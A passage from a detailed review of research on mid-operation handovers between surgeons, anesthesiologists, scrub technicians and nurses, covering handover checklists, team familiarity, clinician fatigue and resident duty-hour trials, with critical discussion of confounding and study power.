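| Hip or knee replacement | 597 | 101 | 97 | 2.7% (during surgery) | 2.3% (during surgery) |
| Shoulder replacement | 74 | 147 | 144 | 22.9% | 12.8% |

The time saved is statistically significant only in breast reduction, and none of the differences in complications are significant. Anatomy probably explains much of this. In a breast reduction, one surgeon can remove tissue on one side while the other closes the opposite side, but a knee has room for only one person to cut at a time. In *Single-event multilevel surgery in cerebral palsy*, Nahm, Ludwig and colleagues likewise found that two attendings were faster in operations that combine about ten procedures on one patient, most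 clearly when there were many procedures.

The comparison groups also differ. In the Finnish study, a surgeon operating alone had only nurses to help, and the second surgeon could be an experienced resident. In the Israeli study, a single attending usually had at least one resident. The Finnish study therefore measures the benefit of adding a second surgeon of any kind, while the Israeli study measures the benefit of replacing a resident with a second attending, which appears to be small.

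Late corrective surgery was more common after two-surgeon breast reductions (11.7%, compared with about 3%), mostly to remove small folds of skin at the ends of scars. Those patients were also followed for nearly twice as long, which gave surgeons more time to notice the folds. The department usually assigned two surgeons to the last case of the day, when staff have a reason to finish promptly, so the 16 minutes saved may not be entirely due to the second surgeon.

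None of these studies tested whether handovers reduce the effects of fatigue. Nahm and colleagues suggested that a single surgeon may tire in operations like those they studied, the longest of which took nearly seven hours, but left the question to future research. Studies of surgeons who operate after a night on duty address fatigue more directly, but they do not examine handovers.

### Changes of scrub technicians and nurses

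Scrub technicians and circulating nurses routinely hand over to colleagues during an operation. The incoming technician has to learn where the instruments are and what the surgeon will want next, and the incoming circulating nurse takes over the count of sponges and needles. Checklists such as SHRIMPS, designed for scrub staff, are meant to keep this information from being lost.

*Evaluating the Impact of Intraoperative Surgical Team Handoffs on Patient Outcomes* (Giugale, Sears and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 814 keyhole or robotic operations to lift prolapsed pelvic organs. The median operation had one change of technician and one change of nurse, counting breaks and shift changes. After adjustment, each change of technician was associated with 13.6 more minutes in the operating room, and each change of nurse with 9.4 more. One of each was therefore associated with 23 more minutes, or 11%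 of the average time in the operating room.

Giugale and colleagues found no link between staff changes and either major complications, which 129 patients had, or the return of the prolapse, which 45 had. With so few events, they could easily have missed a modest effect. A sponge left inside the patient, the most feared result of a miscount, is far too rare for a study of this size to detect.

One study, *Intraoperative Handoffs and Postoperative Complications Among Patients Undergoing Gynecologic Oncology Operations* (2017), did link scrub technician handovers to complications. It covers about 580 women who had major surgery at one hospital, 31.4% of whom had a complication within 30 days. The odds ratio for complications with a change of scrub technician was 2.12 (95% interval 1.00 to 4.47).

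That estimate is implausibly large. If a quarter of women without a change of technician had a complication, an odds ratio of 2.12 would mean that 41% of women with a change had one. A new person passing the instruments seems unlikely to do so much harm, when most studies of anesthesiologists report much smaller effects. The interval also extends down to no effect. The researchers described the analysis as exploratory, and they tested the start time and the order of cases as well as staff changes, which made a chance finding more likely. The length of the operation was among the strongest predictors of complications, so even slightly imperfect adjustment for it would make staff changes look harmful.

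Two other studies measured only time. *Assessment of Team Dynamics and Operative Efficiency in Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* (2023) covers 641 joint replacements by five surgeons. A change of circulating nurse was associated with 19.6 more minutes in the room for hip replacements and 14.0 more for knee replacements. Azzi, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical team turnover and operative time*, studied 235 operations to remove part of a lung. They measured nursing turnover as the number of times a nurse left the room divided by the number of nurses involved, and found that it was associated with 53.7 more minutes of surgery (6.4 to 101).

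### Longer operations have more staff changes

A spoken handover between technicians takes a minute or two. The rest of the extra operating time could be time the new person spends catching up. It could also reflect reverse causation, since longer operations span more breaks and shift changes and therefore have more handovers.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that operations last 205 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 69, as in the Giugale study. Suppose also that the technician changes once every three hours on average, and that these changes never slow the operation down. A regression of length on the number of changes would still show extra minutes for each change.

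| When the technician changes | Apparent extra minutes per change, no adjustment | The same, if adjustment explains half the variation in length |
|---|---|---|
| Every three hours by the clock | 85 | 56 |
| At random times, once in three hours on average | 21 | 11 |

Real schedules are somewhere between the two rows. The 13.6 and 9.4 minutes that Giugale and colleagues reported are at or below the bottom of this range, so reverse causation could account for all of them. The same is true of the nursing changes in joint replacement. Staff changes may still add time, but these studies cannot measure how much.

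Such associations can be misleading. In the joint replacement study, operations took 26 to 30 minutes longer when the surgeon's preferred vendor, a representative of the company that makes the implant, was present. This is probably because surgeons ask for a particular representative when they expect a difficult case or an unfamiliar implant, not because the representative slows them down by that much.

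A better study would count only the staff changes in an initial period, such as the first 90 minutes, of operations that all lasted at least that long, and then compare the time remaining. Longer operations would then not have more time in which a change could be counted. Because shifts change at a fixed hour, researchers could also compare operations of the same planned length that started at slightly different times.

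### Teams that know each other

Researchers have also studied whether patients do better when the same people regularly work together. *Operating room organization and surgical performance* (Pasquer, Ducarroz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 76 studies, 15 of them on team stability. Five found fewer complications with stable teams, and others linked stability to shorter operations and lower costs.

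The reviewers call the literature scarce and of poor quality. Of the 76 studies, 67 were observational and only four were randomized trials, and the average score was 1.26 out of 3 on a very simple quality scale. The reviewers cite the Bern wound-closure study in support of stable teams, but patients in that study had fewer procedures for infection when the team changed.

Some larger studies have looked at particular pairs of team members. Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on “The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant on patient outcomes”*, summarize a study by Stelzl and colleagues of 8,546 operations in 14 departments, in which complications fell markedly over the first 15 operations that a surgeon and an assistant did together. Pasquer and colleagues describe a heart surgery study by Awtry and colleagues, in which death rates were lower when the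 surgeon and the anesthesiologist had worked together more.

Familiarity with the nurses may also matter. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* links more shared experience between surgeon and scrub nurse to shorter operations across many kinds of surgery. In *Effects of a fixed nurse team in the orthopaedic surgery operating room*, surgical infections became less common after a hospital introduced fixed teams of nurses. But the study compared these patients with earlier ones, so other improvements at the hospital in the meantime could have contributed.

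Familiar teams are also more likely to work on planned daytime operations, while whoever is on call handles emergencies at night. As with anesthesia handovers, time of day could explain some of the apparent benefit of familiarity.

How well staff know the surgeon is also separate from whether they stay for the whole operation, since a nurse who has worked with the surgeon a hundred times can still take over partway through. If shared experience does help patients, it matters who takes over, as well as how often staff change. A hospital could keep a small group of relief technicians for each specialty, so that most of them are well past their first 15 operations with the surgeon. This would be much easier than keeping every technician in the room until the end.

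## What is lost and gained at the handover, and whether checklists help

A handover can harm a patient if the outgoing clinician leaves out something important, or help if the newcomer notices a mistake. Many hospitals use checklists to prevent omissions. Clinicians who use one during an operation pass on more information, but researchers have barely studied whether they then make fewer errors, and only one large study suggests that their patients do better.

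### Five minutes at the head of the table

This invented case covers the items that handover checklists usually include. An anesthesiologist has been looking after a 68-year-old man since 1 p.m. while a surgeon removes part of his bowel. At 5 p.m. a colleague arrives to take over for the rest of the operation.

In the first minute of the handover, the outgoing anesthesiologist gives the patient's name, allergies, medical history and operation while the incoming one looks at the monitor. The blood pressure is 105 over 60, which looks fine.

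Next they discuss the airway. The breathing tube was hard to place, which does not matter while it is in. But the incoming anesthesiologist will take it out at the end of the operation and must be ready to put it back if the man cannot breathe well enough without it.

In the third minute, the outgoing anesthesiologist covers drugs. The patient had an antibiotic at 1 p.m., and another dose is due about now. He had a muscle relaxant 20 minutes ago, so he cannot breathe for himself. A pump is giving him a drug that raises blood pressure, and the outgoing anesthesiologist has doubled the rate since 4:30. The blood pressure reading of 105 now looks less reassuring, because it takes twice as much drug to keep it there.

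In the fourth minute they go over blood and fluids. The suction bottle holds 600 milliliters of blood, but the sponges have soaked up more. The patient has produced little urine in the past hour. Two units of blood are ready if he needs them.

The last minute of the handover covers what happens next. The surgeon is separating the bowel from a large vein and expects to need another 90 minutes, after which the man will go to intensive care. The newcomer asks questions, tells the surgeon that she is taking over, and checks the pumps and the drip before her colleague leaves.

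One of the two anesthesiologists has to watch the patient throughout the handover, and the surgeon may interrupt. If the outgoing anesthesiologist forgets to mention the pump, the incoming one sees a blood pressure that appears normal and may take some time to realize that it isn't.

### What the record leaves out

The newcomer can look up much of this. *What We've Got Here Is Failure to Communicate*, an article on communication errors in anesthesia, describes an accurate anesthetic record as a written handover that complements the spoken one. But the record mostly contains measurements and doses, with few of the reasons behind them.

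| Topic | What the record usually shows | What the first anesthesiologist may need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Airway | Size of the tube, number of attempts | What finally worked |
| Drugs | Doses and times | How strongly the patient reacted |
| Blood loss | The latest estimate | That the estimate is an hour old |
| Blood pressure | Every reading since the start | That it fell when the surgeon pressed on a large vein |
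| Drip | Size and position | That it runs only while the arm is straight |
| Surgery | Type of operation, start time | What the surgeon is worried about |

The anesthesia record can also be wrong. Comparisons of electronic records with pharmacy transactions commonly find that the total doses of controlled drugs differ in about 16% of cases. Errors persisted in about 5% of cases even when clinicians got feedback almost immediately.

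Yaster and colleagues describe a handover tool in the electronic health record at Wake Forest. The screen shows the preoperative note, the drugs given so far, fluid totals, estimated blood loss and vital signs. It then prompts the two clinicians to discuss expected changes, the patient's immediate needs, any concerns and the plan for after surgery. This division seems sensible because the clinicians can spend their few minutes on what the newcomer cannot look up.

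### Knowing the numbers and knowing what they mean

Researchers divide situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, perception is noticing that the blood pressure is 105, comprehension is realizing that only a drug is keeping it there, and projection is expecting it to collapse if the surgeon tears a vein. An incoming clinician can get most of the first level from the monitor within seconds, but the other two depend much more on what the outgoing clinician explains.

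For *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) had two experts review reports from a German critical incident reporting system. They found situation awareness errors in 81.5% of the cases: perception errors in 38.0%, comprehension errors in 31.5% and projection errors in 12.0%. The cases included incidents of all kinds, so the figures don't measure how often a handover was to blame. But they suggest that clinicians often make errors even when the information is in front of them, and a handover could make such errors more likely.

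Zou and colleagues suggest that after a handover the newcomer may misread a trend, act on it too slowly, or take over before making a plan. Louise Sun and colleagues add that in heart surgery the replacement often has little time to gain "an intuitive grasp of the patient's physiology". The first anesthesiologist has seen how the patient responded to each dose over several hours and can't convey all of that in five minutes.

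Losses can build up over several handovers. If each clinician passed on 80% of what they knew, and nobody recovered the rest from the record, 64% would remain after two handovers and 51% after three. Schiavi and colleagues tested series of handovers in a simulation center, where residents and senior anesthesiologists handed over the same invented case from memory or with a tool generated from the electronic record. They scored each of 25 pieces of information from 0 to 2. Azizi Darbandi, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured Intraoperative Patient Handover among Anesthesia Providers* that a substantial part of the information was lost along the way and that the tool prevented only some of the loss.

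This might help explain why the Cleveland researchers found a clear link with harm after two or more handovers but not after one. But in a real operation, clinicians can recover information by examining the patient or asking the surgeon, which is harder in a simulation.

### Mistakes that the newcomer catches

The best-known evidence that newcomers catch errors comes from *Critical incidents associated with intraoperative exchanges of anesthesia personnel* (1982). Cooper, Long and colleagues used interviews with 91 anesthesia clinicians, which had produced 1,089 reports of preventable errors and equipment failures. Of these, 96 (9%) involved a relief anesthetist, a colleague who had taken over from the first anesthetist. In 28 of the 96, the relief anesthetist discovered the error or its cause. The researchers found no case in which a relief anesthetist had caused a bad outcome for the patient.

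Relief anesthetists did not necessarily cause all of the other 68 incidents. They could be involved because they made a mistake, inherited one without noticing it, or were in charge when a machine happened to fail.

The count of 28 errors caught and no patients harmed probably makes handovers look better than they are, because clinicians can report only the incidents they notice. They know about a mistake that a newcomer finds, but probably not about a complication that an omission causes days later. The interviews also cannot show whether errors were more or less common with a handover, because that would require knowing how many operations had one.

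Monitors may also now detect some of the errors that a relief anesthetist would have caught in 1982. Pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and sound an alarm when it falls, became standard only after Cooper's study.

Still, a newcomer could help. In the invented case, the first anesthesiologist may have blamed the low blood pressure on the anesthetic and treated it by turning up the pump a little at a time. Within two minutes, the newcomer hears about the pump, the soaked sponges and the lack of urine, and may think of bleeding. The Vanderbilt researchers gave a similar explanation for the better outcomes of patients whose anesthesia clinician took a break.

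A good handover could weaken this benefit if the outgoing clinician passes on a mistaken diagnosis along with the facts. A newcomer who first hears that the patient is "just sensitive to the anesthetic" has less reason to look for bleeding. Giving the numbers before the interpretation may be better, although the checklist studies described below did not test the order.

### What clinicians report

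Choromanski and colleagues surveyed 216 American anesthesia clinicians online, and 85% said they had at some point received too little information at a handover. About half had no handover protocol at their hospital, and 88% of those who had one thought it inadequate.

When asked how often they had experienced complications or mismanagement due to a poor handover, 7% of respondents said never, 60% rarely, 31% sometimes and 3% frequently. A later review said that 93% of clinicians reported such problems, which is correct but sounds more alarming than the most common answer, "rarely".

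Testa and Emery (2014), in *Understanding the perceptions and experiences of Certified Registered Nurse Anaesthetists regarding handovers*, asked ten nurse anesthetists in the Boston area about their handovers. All of them used the patient's preoperative assessment form to organize the handover. But other staff sometimes needed the form at the same time, and one participant often found that the airway section had not been properly filled in. Another thought clinicians would eventually miss something on a four- or five-page form.

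Seniority also hindered handovers. One participant tried to brief a senior colleague, who told her that he knew how to read and hurried her along. She was worried that the position of the patient's arm might stop the drip from working, and he could not have learned this from the chart.

All ten participants wanted standardized handovers. One had worked with a posted guideline, but "no one ever took the time to go over that sheet". With only ten volunteers, all recruited through one training program, the study cannot show how common these problems are. Their accounts are useful because they describe obstacles that a printed list does not remove, such as a colleague who won't listen.

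In interviews about operating-room teams, Ramjaun, Hammond Mobilio and Wright (2023, *Beyond the surgical safety checklist*) found another obstacle: participants often assumed that team members were interchangeable and that trained staff could decide whether to hand over without consulting the rest of the team. But an anesthesiologist who doesn't ask may leave just before the most dangerous part of the operation, and a surgeon who doesn't know that the anesthesiologist has changed won't know to repeat earlier comments about the bleeding.

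### More information passed on

In *An electronic checklist improves transfer and retention of critical information* (2015), Agarwala and colleagues tested whether a checklist improves what anesthesiologists tell each other. They observed 69 handovers, 39 with an electronic checklist and 30 without, and afterwards questioned the clinicians who took over to find out what they had retained. The table shows the main improvements.

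| | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **Outgoing anesthesiologist mentioned** | | |
| Possible areas of concern | 57% | 92% |
| Plan for after surgery | 43% | 92% |
| Blood loss | 57% | 85% |
| Urine output | 52% | 85% |
| Drugs that raise blood pressure | 44% | 85% |
| Drugs against nausea | 15% | 46% |
| **Newcomer knew afterwards** | | |
| Which antibiotic the patient had | 75% | 97% |
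| Which muscle relaxant | 63% | 97% |
| How much fluid | 72% | 97% |

The first row may matter most, because the outgoing clinician's worries are the item least likely to be in the record. The improvement in that row was 35 percentage points (95% interval roughly 16 to 55). Improvements in the last three rows matter less if the incoming clinician would have looked up the information anyway.

The outgoing anesthesiologist introduced the newcomer to the operating team in 3% of handovers without the checklist and 51% with it.

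Clinicians could choose whether to use the checklist, and by the end of the study they did so in 60% of handovers. More careful clinicians may have used it more often, which would explain some of the improvement. Staff also knew about the new checklist, which may have made them more thorough in general.

In *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of a checklist from that of training. They observed 120 handovers between scrub staff or between circulating staff at two teaching hospitals in Tabriz, Iran. They adapted an existing checklist, SWITCH, which stands for surgical procedure, wet (fluids and drugs), instruments, tissue, counts and "have you any questions?". Half of the handovers took place before a 30-minute training session. After it, some staff used the checklist and others handed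 over as usual.

| | Before training | After training, no checklist | After training, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information omitted, scrub staff | 18.0% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Information omitted, circulating staff | 17.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| Average length, scrub staff | 92 seconds | 118 seconds | 128 seconds |
| Average length, circulating staff | 67 seconds | 76 seconds | 85 seconds |

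(The paper's abstract gives slightly different starting figures, 19.5% for scrub staff and 16.8% for circulating staff.)

The researchers scored the handovers against 17 items. After the training and with the checklist, scrub staff passed on about one more item per handover, and their handovers took 36 seconds longer. Trained staff without the checklist improved about half as much, but that improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The gain for circulating staff was only about half an item.

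Staff did not seem to mind the longer handovers. The share who agreed that the length of the handover was an effective use of their time rose from 40% before the training to 93% afterwards.

The largest improvement comes from the Lexington VA Medical Center in Kentucky, where a staff member had complained about poor handovers between scrub technicians. In *Surgical Intraoperative Handoff Initiative*, Stephens, Anderson and colleagues audited 23 operations in 2022 and found that technicians passed on an average of 34.4% of the critical items. They then worked with the staff to devise SHRIMPS, a list that covers sharps and sponges, hidden or held items, replaced items, instruments and implants, medications, the procedure so far, and specimens. A hidden item might be a sponge packed behind an organ, where the new technician cannot see it.

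The hospital posted the list on the wall of every operating room. In the first 15 operations that Stephens and colleagues observed afterwards, technicians passed on 99.6% of the items, in an average of 76 seconds. In the next 68, which covered all surgical specialties, they passed on 98.2% in about 69 seconds. Audits showed that technicians often forgot to tell the surgeon about the change, so the team added "surgeon aware" to the first S.

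This change is cheap and impressive, but the Lexington team measured success with the same list that was on the wall. Nasiri and colleagues used a separate set of items from a professional association and found a much smaller gain. Before any training, the Iranian scrub staff left out 18% of the items, compared with 66% for the Lexington technicians. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in practice, but the results also depend on which items the researchers counted. Technicians may also become less thorough when nobody is checking.

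### Fewer errors

None of these three teams counted errors. Stephens and colleagues wrote that SHRIMPS had reduced potential risks to patients, but they recorded only what technicians said and how long it took. In Iran, the share of staff who agreed that mistakes were rare under the current handover process rose from 50% to 93%, but this reflects the opinion of people who had just taken part in a project to improve handovers.

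Most of the error figures that reviewers quote come from handovers outside the operating room. Zou and colleagues cite a 23% fall in medical errors after hospitals standardized handovers, which matches a well-known study of residents on children's wards, where one doctor hands over many patients at the end of a shift. They also cite a checklist that staff used when patients arrived in the recovery room, after which low-oxygen events became 5.6 times less common. During an operation, the incoming clinician can see the patient, the monitor and usually the surgeon, so a checklist might prevent fewer errors.

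Passing on more items does not guarantee fewer errors. A newcomer who isn't told about the last antibiotic dose can find it in the record within seconds if she thinks to look. A long list can also obscure the most important item. Zou and colleagues describe a recommended checklist with more than 24 items, and warn that a spoken handover without clear priorities wastes time. In the invented case, the newcomer needs to hear about the doubled pump rate much more than about the anti-nausea drug.

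Researchers could measure some errors fairly easily. The electronic record shows when a repeat dose of antibiotic was due and when the patient got it, so a hospital could compare how often doses were late with and without a checklist. Such errors are much more common than deaths, so a trial that counted them could be much smaller than one that counted deaths.

### Better outcomes for patients

The main evidence on outcomes comes from Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist, which began a campaign in 2019 to make clinicians use its handover tool. The hospital reports that use rose from about 30% to 90% of handovers. Saha and Segal had found extra risk among patients with a handover, and that risk declined over the same period. Segal called this the first known data to show that structured handovers improve patient outcomes.

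The comparison is better than a simple before-and-after study. If surgery at Wake Forest had become safer for everyone, patients without a handover would have benefited too, and the gap between the groups would not necessarily have narrowed. But the gap could also have narrowed because the mix of patients who had a handover changed. The pandemic changed surgery schedules and staffing in the last two years of the study, which ended in 2021.

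Saha and Segal were more cautious in their paper than the press release was. Yaster and colleagues quote them as calling the decline modest and acknowledging that they had not checked how well clinicians handed over patients. An icon on the anesthesia record counted as use of the tool, even if the clinician had opened the tool and ignored it.

Saha and Segal argued that such cases strengthen their conclusion, because handovers in which clinicians ignored the tool would make it look less effective than it is. This is true if the tool caused the improvement. But if many clinicians only clicked on it, something else probably caused the improvement. The same problem affects MPOG's quality measure for handovers between in-room providers, which requires clinicians to document the handover and its key elements. A hospital could score well even if incoming clinicians still know too little about the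 patient.

Azizi Darbandi and colleagues are much more confident. They reviewed 17 publications, concluded that structured handovers should be a standard of care, and wrote that they are associated with "reductions in postoperative morbidity". But by their own summaries, only six of the 17 tested a tool or training, one of them in a simulation, and the improvements were in communication.

Five of the others are cohort studies that compared patients with and without handovers, including the Ontario and Cleveland studies. The rest are two meta-analyses, two surveys, an observational study of how clinicians hand over, and an opinion article, although the reviewers had planned to exclude editorials. The reviewers left out Saha and Segal's study, which would best support their claim about morbidity.

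A hospital can still reasonably adopt a checklist without proof that it saves lives, because it takes about a minute per handover and is unlikely to do harm. But the evidence is too weak for a hospital to assume that a checklist has made its handovers safe.

The randomized trial in Houston, which counts serious complications within 30 days, should provide better evidence. Its results do not seem to have appeared yet, and they may not settle the question. If 10% of patients have a serious complication, which is close to the Cleveland rate, a trial of 4,500 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 7.6%. The chance would be somewhat lower because the trial assigns whole floors rather than individual patients.

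A checklist can prevent only the harm that handovers cause, unless it also helps incoming clinicians find earlier mistakes. If each handover adds at most 0.8 percentage points to the risk, as estimated in the Cleveland study, a perfect checklist would lower the rate from 10% to 9.2%, and a trial would need about 43,000 patients to detect that difference reliably. If the harm is as large as the Ontario estimate of 5.8 extra complications per 100 handovers, the Houston study should be able to detect the effect of a tool that prevents half of it.

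## Evidence on tired clinicians and shorter shifts

A newcomer occasionally catches a mistake, but otherwise the benefit of a handover depends on how much harm a tired clinician would do by staying. Laboratory tests suggest that this harm could be considerable. Studies of real operations have mostly found little or no extra harm, although tired surgeons can often avoid the riskiest work. Shorter shifts have not clearly helped patients in randomized trials either.

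*Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance* summarizes a review by Reijmerink and colleagues of 24 simulator studies and 110 studies of real work. Lack of sleep worsened results in about half of the simulator studies but only a third of the studies of real work. One simulator experiment found that technical skill fell by up to 30%. When real patients did worse, it was usually on only a few of the outcomes measured, as tends to happen by chance when researchers test many outcomes. Many of the studies of real work did not measure how much the surgeons had slept.

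### Surgeons who operated the night before

Eric Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Perioperative Outcomes Among Surgeons Who Operated the Night Before*, studied 498,234 daytime operations by 1,131 surgeons at 20 US institutions. In 13,098 of these (2.6%), the attending surgeon had also operated between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. the previous night. The researchers compared each surgeon's results after a night of operating with the same surgeon's results on other days, so differences in skill between surgeons who often work at night and those who rarely do could not distort the comparison.

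After adjustment, 5.89% of patients died in hospital or had a major complication when the surgeon had operated the night before, compared with 5.87% when the surgeon had not. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.47 percentage points lower after night work to 0.51 points higher, and the upper end equals one extra death or major complication per 196 operations. The study therefore rules out a large average harm from operating the night before, but not a small one.

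This study is probably weaker evidence about exhausted surgeons than it appears. A surgeon who finished at 11:30 p.m. and then slept for seven hours counts as having operated overnight, just like one who operated until dawn. The major complications were sepsis, pneumonia, heart attack, blood clots and stroke, but not bleeding or an unplanned return to the operating room, which are more direct results of clumsy surgery. Wound infections, a secondary outcome, were not clearly more common either.

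An earlier Canadian study had a similar result. *Outcomes of daytime procedures performed by attending surgeons after night work* (Govindarajan, Urbach, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used Ontario records of 12 kinds of planned procedure. It matched each patient whose doctor had treated patients after midnight with one who had the same procedure from the same doctor on a day that did not follow such night work. Among about 39,000 patients, 22.2% in the night-work group died, returned to hospital or had a complication, compared with 22.4% in the other group.

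### How cancelled operations could hide an effect

Both studies include only operations that took place. A surgeon who has been up all night can postpone a planned operation, ask a colleague to do it, move the hardest case to another day or let a well-rested assistant do more of the work. The surgeons who feel worst are the most likely to do this, so surgeons who felt fit to operate did a disproportionate share of the remaining operations. Comparing operations by the same surgeon does not solve this problem, because the surgeon's choice differs from day to day.

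In a hypothetical example, surgeons plan 1,000 operations for the morning after night work and are badly tired for 200 of them. If severe fatigue raises the risk of a bad outcome from 5.9% to 8.9%, we would expect six more bad outcomes among those 200 operations.

| | Operations performed | Bad outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations go ahead | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| Surgeons postpone 150 of the 200 riskiest | 850 | 52 | 6.1% |

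Severe fatigue is equally dangerous in both rows, but fatigue raises the average rate by 0.6 percentage points in the first row and only 0.2 points in the second. The first increase is just outside the interval that Eric Sun and colleagues reported, and the second is well inside it.

The American data contain a faint sign of such rearrangement. Operations after a night of work were 4.7 minutes shorter than others (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7), after adjustment for the type of operation. Eric Sun and colleagues thought this difference too small to be meaningful. Shorter operations would be an odd effect of fatigue, but we would expect them if surgeons had moved some of their longer cases to another day. Surgeons may also have been hurrying to get home.

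The results are still reassuring for a hospital that lets surgeons cancel operations, since they describe what happens when surgeons can use their own judgment. They are less relevant to handovers, because nobody can postpone an operation that has already started.

### Work earlier the same day

A French study, *Influence of the Surgeon's First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes* (Dagnino, Polazzi and colleagues, 2025), found that surgeons' later patients did better than their first of the day. If fatigue built up during a normal day, the later patients should have done worse. The study followed 7,979 planned operations by 44 attending surgeons at four university hospitals. The American College of Surgeons summarized it for members in *First Operation of the Day May Be Associated with Worse Patient Outcomes* in June 2026, when the study was due to appear in print.

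The researchers added up the minutes each surgeon had already spent operating that day. Their composite outcome was death, a major complication, an unplanned second operation or a long stay in intensive care within 30 days. It occurred in 20.7% of patients who were first on the surgeon's list and 12.5% of later patients. After adjustment for the patient's risk and the surgeon's age and academic rank, later patients had 0.85 times the risk (0.76 to 0.95), an absolute reduction of 3.1 percentage points (1.0 to 5.0).

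Dagnino and colleagues suggest that surgeons may need to warm up, for instance on a simulator. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that many surgeons schedule the hardest case first. First operations lasted 125 minutes on average, compared with 72 for later ones, and an operation that takes all day can only be the first. Adjustment removed more than half the original gap, so imperfect adjustment could well account for the rest.

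The time of day gives some evidence for the simpler explanation, that surgeons tend to put complex cases first. First patients did worse mainly when the surgeon's list began before noon, whereas a lack of warm-up should also affect surgeons who start later. However, when operations were divided into four equal groups by complexity, first patients tended to do worse within each group. If the complexity scores were accurate, putting complex cases first would not explain this.

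The study found no evidence that an ordinary day's work makes surgeons less safe. Patients whose surgeon had already operated for more than 90 minutes had 0.86 times the risk of first patients (0.75 to 0.98), almost the same as for later patients overall. But 90 minutes is a short time, and the study excluded night operations and emergencies. It also counted only time spent on earlier operations, so a surgeon in the tenth hour of the day's first operation would be recorded as having done no earlier work.

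Regular sleep may matter separately from hours worked. *Regular Sleep Schedules May Improve Surgical Safety and Reduce Burnout among surgeons* (Sylvia, 2026) describes a study that found more major adverse events among patients whose surgeons had considerable "social jet lag", meaning that they slept at very different times on workdays and days off. A handover would not correct this, since the surgeon already has the problem when the operation begins.

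### Anesthesiologists after 16 hours

Until recently, there was little evidence of this kind on anesthesiologists. *Work-related fatigue in anesthesia and intensive care medicine*, a German review, cites a survey in which 44% of anesthesiologists said they had made an error because of fatigue, and 3% said that such an error had harmed a patient. It also cites a meta-analysis of almost 3 million patients in which deaths were 1.16 times as common after out-of-hours surgery. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue, because patients who need surgery at night are often sicker and fewer staff are around.

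A 2026 study by Dixit and colleagues is much more like the studies of surgeons. It used 1,648,720 operations from the MPOG registry of anesthesia records and compared each of 1,711 attending anesthesiologists with themselves across different operations. In 11,556 operations (0.7%), the attending had been working in operating rooms for at least 16 hours without a break when the case began.

The researchers also adjusted for the hour at which surgery started. In effect, they compared an anesthesiologist who begins a case at midnight after working since 7 a.m. with the same person beginning a midnight case after a shorter stretch of work. This removes much of the day-night difference that distorts the out-of-hours figures.

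ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) gives the adjusted results.

| | 16 hours or more | Less than 16 hours | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or major complication | 12.1% | 12.0% | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) |
| Death in hospital | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |

If fatigue caused the second difference, it led to about one extra death for every 330 of these operations, or about 35 deaths in the whole study. This result is concerning but does not establish an effect, because death was one of eight secondary outcomes and its P value of 0.009 would just miss significance under the strictest correction for multiple testing.

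The results for other cut-offs are hard to reconcile with growing fatigue, which would be expected to raise risk most in the latest cases. When Dixit and colleagues lowered the threshold from 16 hours to 12, the difference in the composite outcome rose to 1.1 points (0.8 to 1.5), and when they raised it to 20 hours, the difference disappeared. Since cases after 16 hours were on average hardly worse than the rest, most of the excess at the 12-hour threshold must come from cases that began between 12 and 16 hours. However, a separate analysis by bands did find more risk between 16 and 20 hours.

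Attendings who have worked for 13 hours may often be dealing with a disrupted schedule, which is also a common reason for a handover. Some of those who worked beyond 20 hours may have slept between cases. The registry records when an anesthesiologist signs in to a case, but not whether they were resting or answering calls on the ward at other times.

The study also concerns attendings, and the in-room provider working with them might have come on duty an hour earlier. ReachMD reports no significant difference in results for cases with such a provider, but the study did not measure how tired the provider was, so it does not show how much a tired in-room provider would harm the patient.

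### Two trials that relaxed the limits on residents

The long debate about residents' working hours also involves both fatigue and handovers, since shorter shifts give residents more rest but require them to hand over patients more often. In 2011, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programs, limited first-year residents to 16 hours in a row. Two large trials then randomly assigned training programs to follow either the standard rules or more flexible ones that allowed longer shifts. Residents in both groups still had to average no more than 80 hours a week.

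Both were noninferiority trials, which test whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. A program of long shifts can pass even if it harms some patients, as long as the harm is probably smaller than the margin.

The FIRST trial (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees), published by Bilimoria and colleagues in 2016, covered 117 general surgery programs from July 2014 to June 2015. Programs in the flexible group could ignore the limits on shift length and time off between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% in the flexible group and 9.0% in the standard group died or had a serious complication within 30 days. The odds ratio was 0.96, with a 92% interval of 0.87 to 1.06, so the results are compatible with anything from about 1.1 percentage points fewer deaths or serious complications under flexible rules to 0.5 points more.

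The flexible rules did improve continuity. In a survey, 7.0% of residents in the flexible group said they had left during an operation because of duty-hour limits, compared with 13.2% in the standard group. Fewer had handed over patients with active problems (32.0%, compared with 46.3%). Patients overall had no detectable benefit. This is mildly reassuring about handovers, but the people leaving were trainees, and the attending surgeon normally stayed.

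Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, point out that first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room, so their shifts may have little effect on surgical complications. FIRST also let each program decide how to use its scheduling freedom and did not record how many patients each resident looked after.

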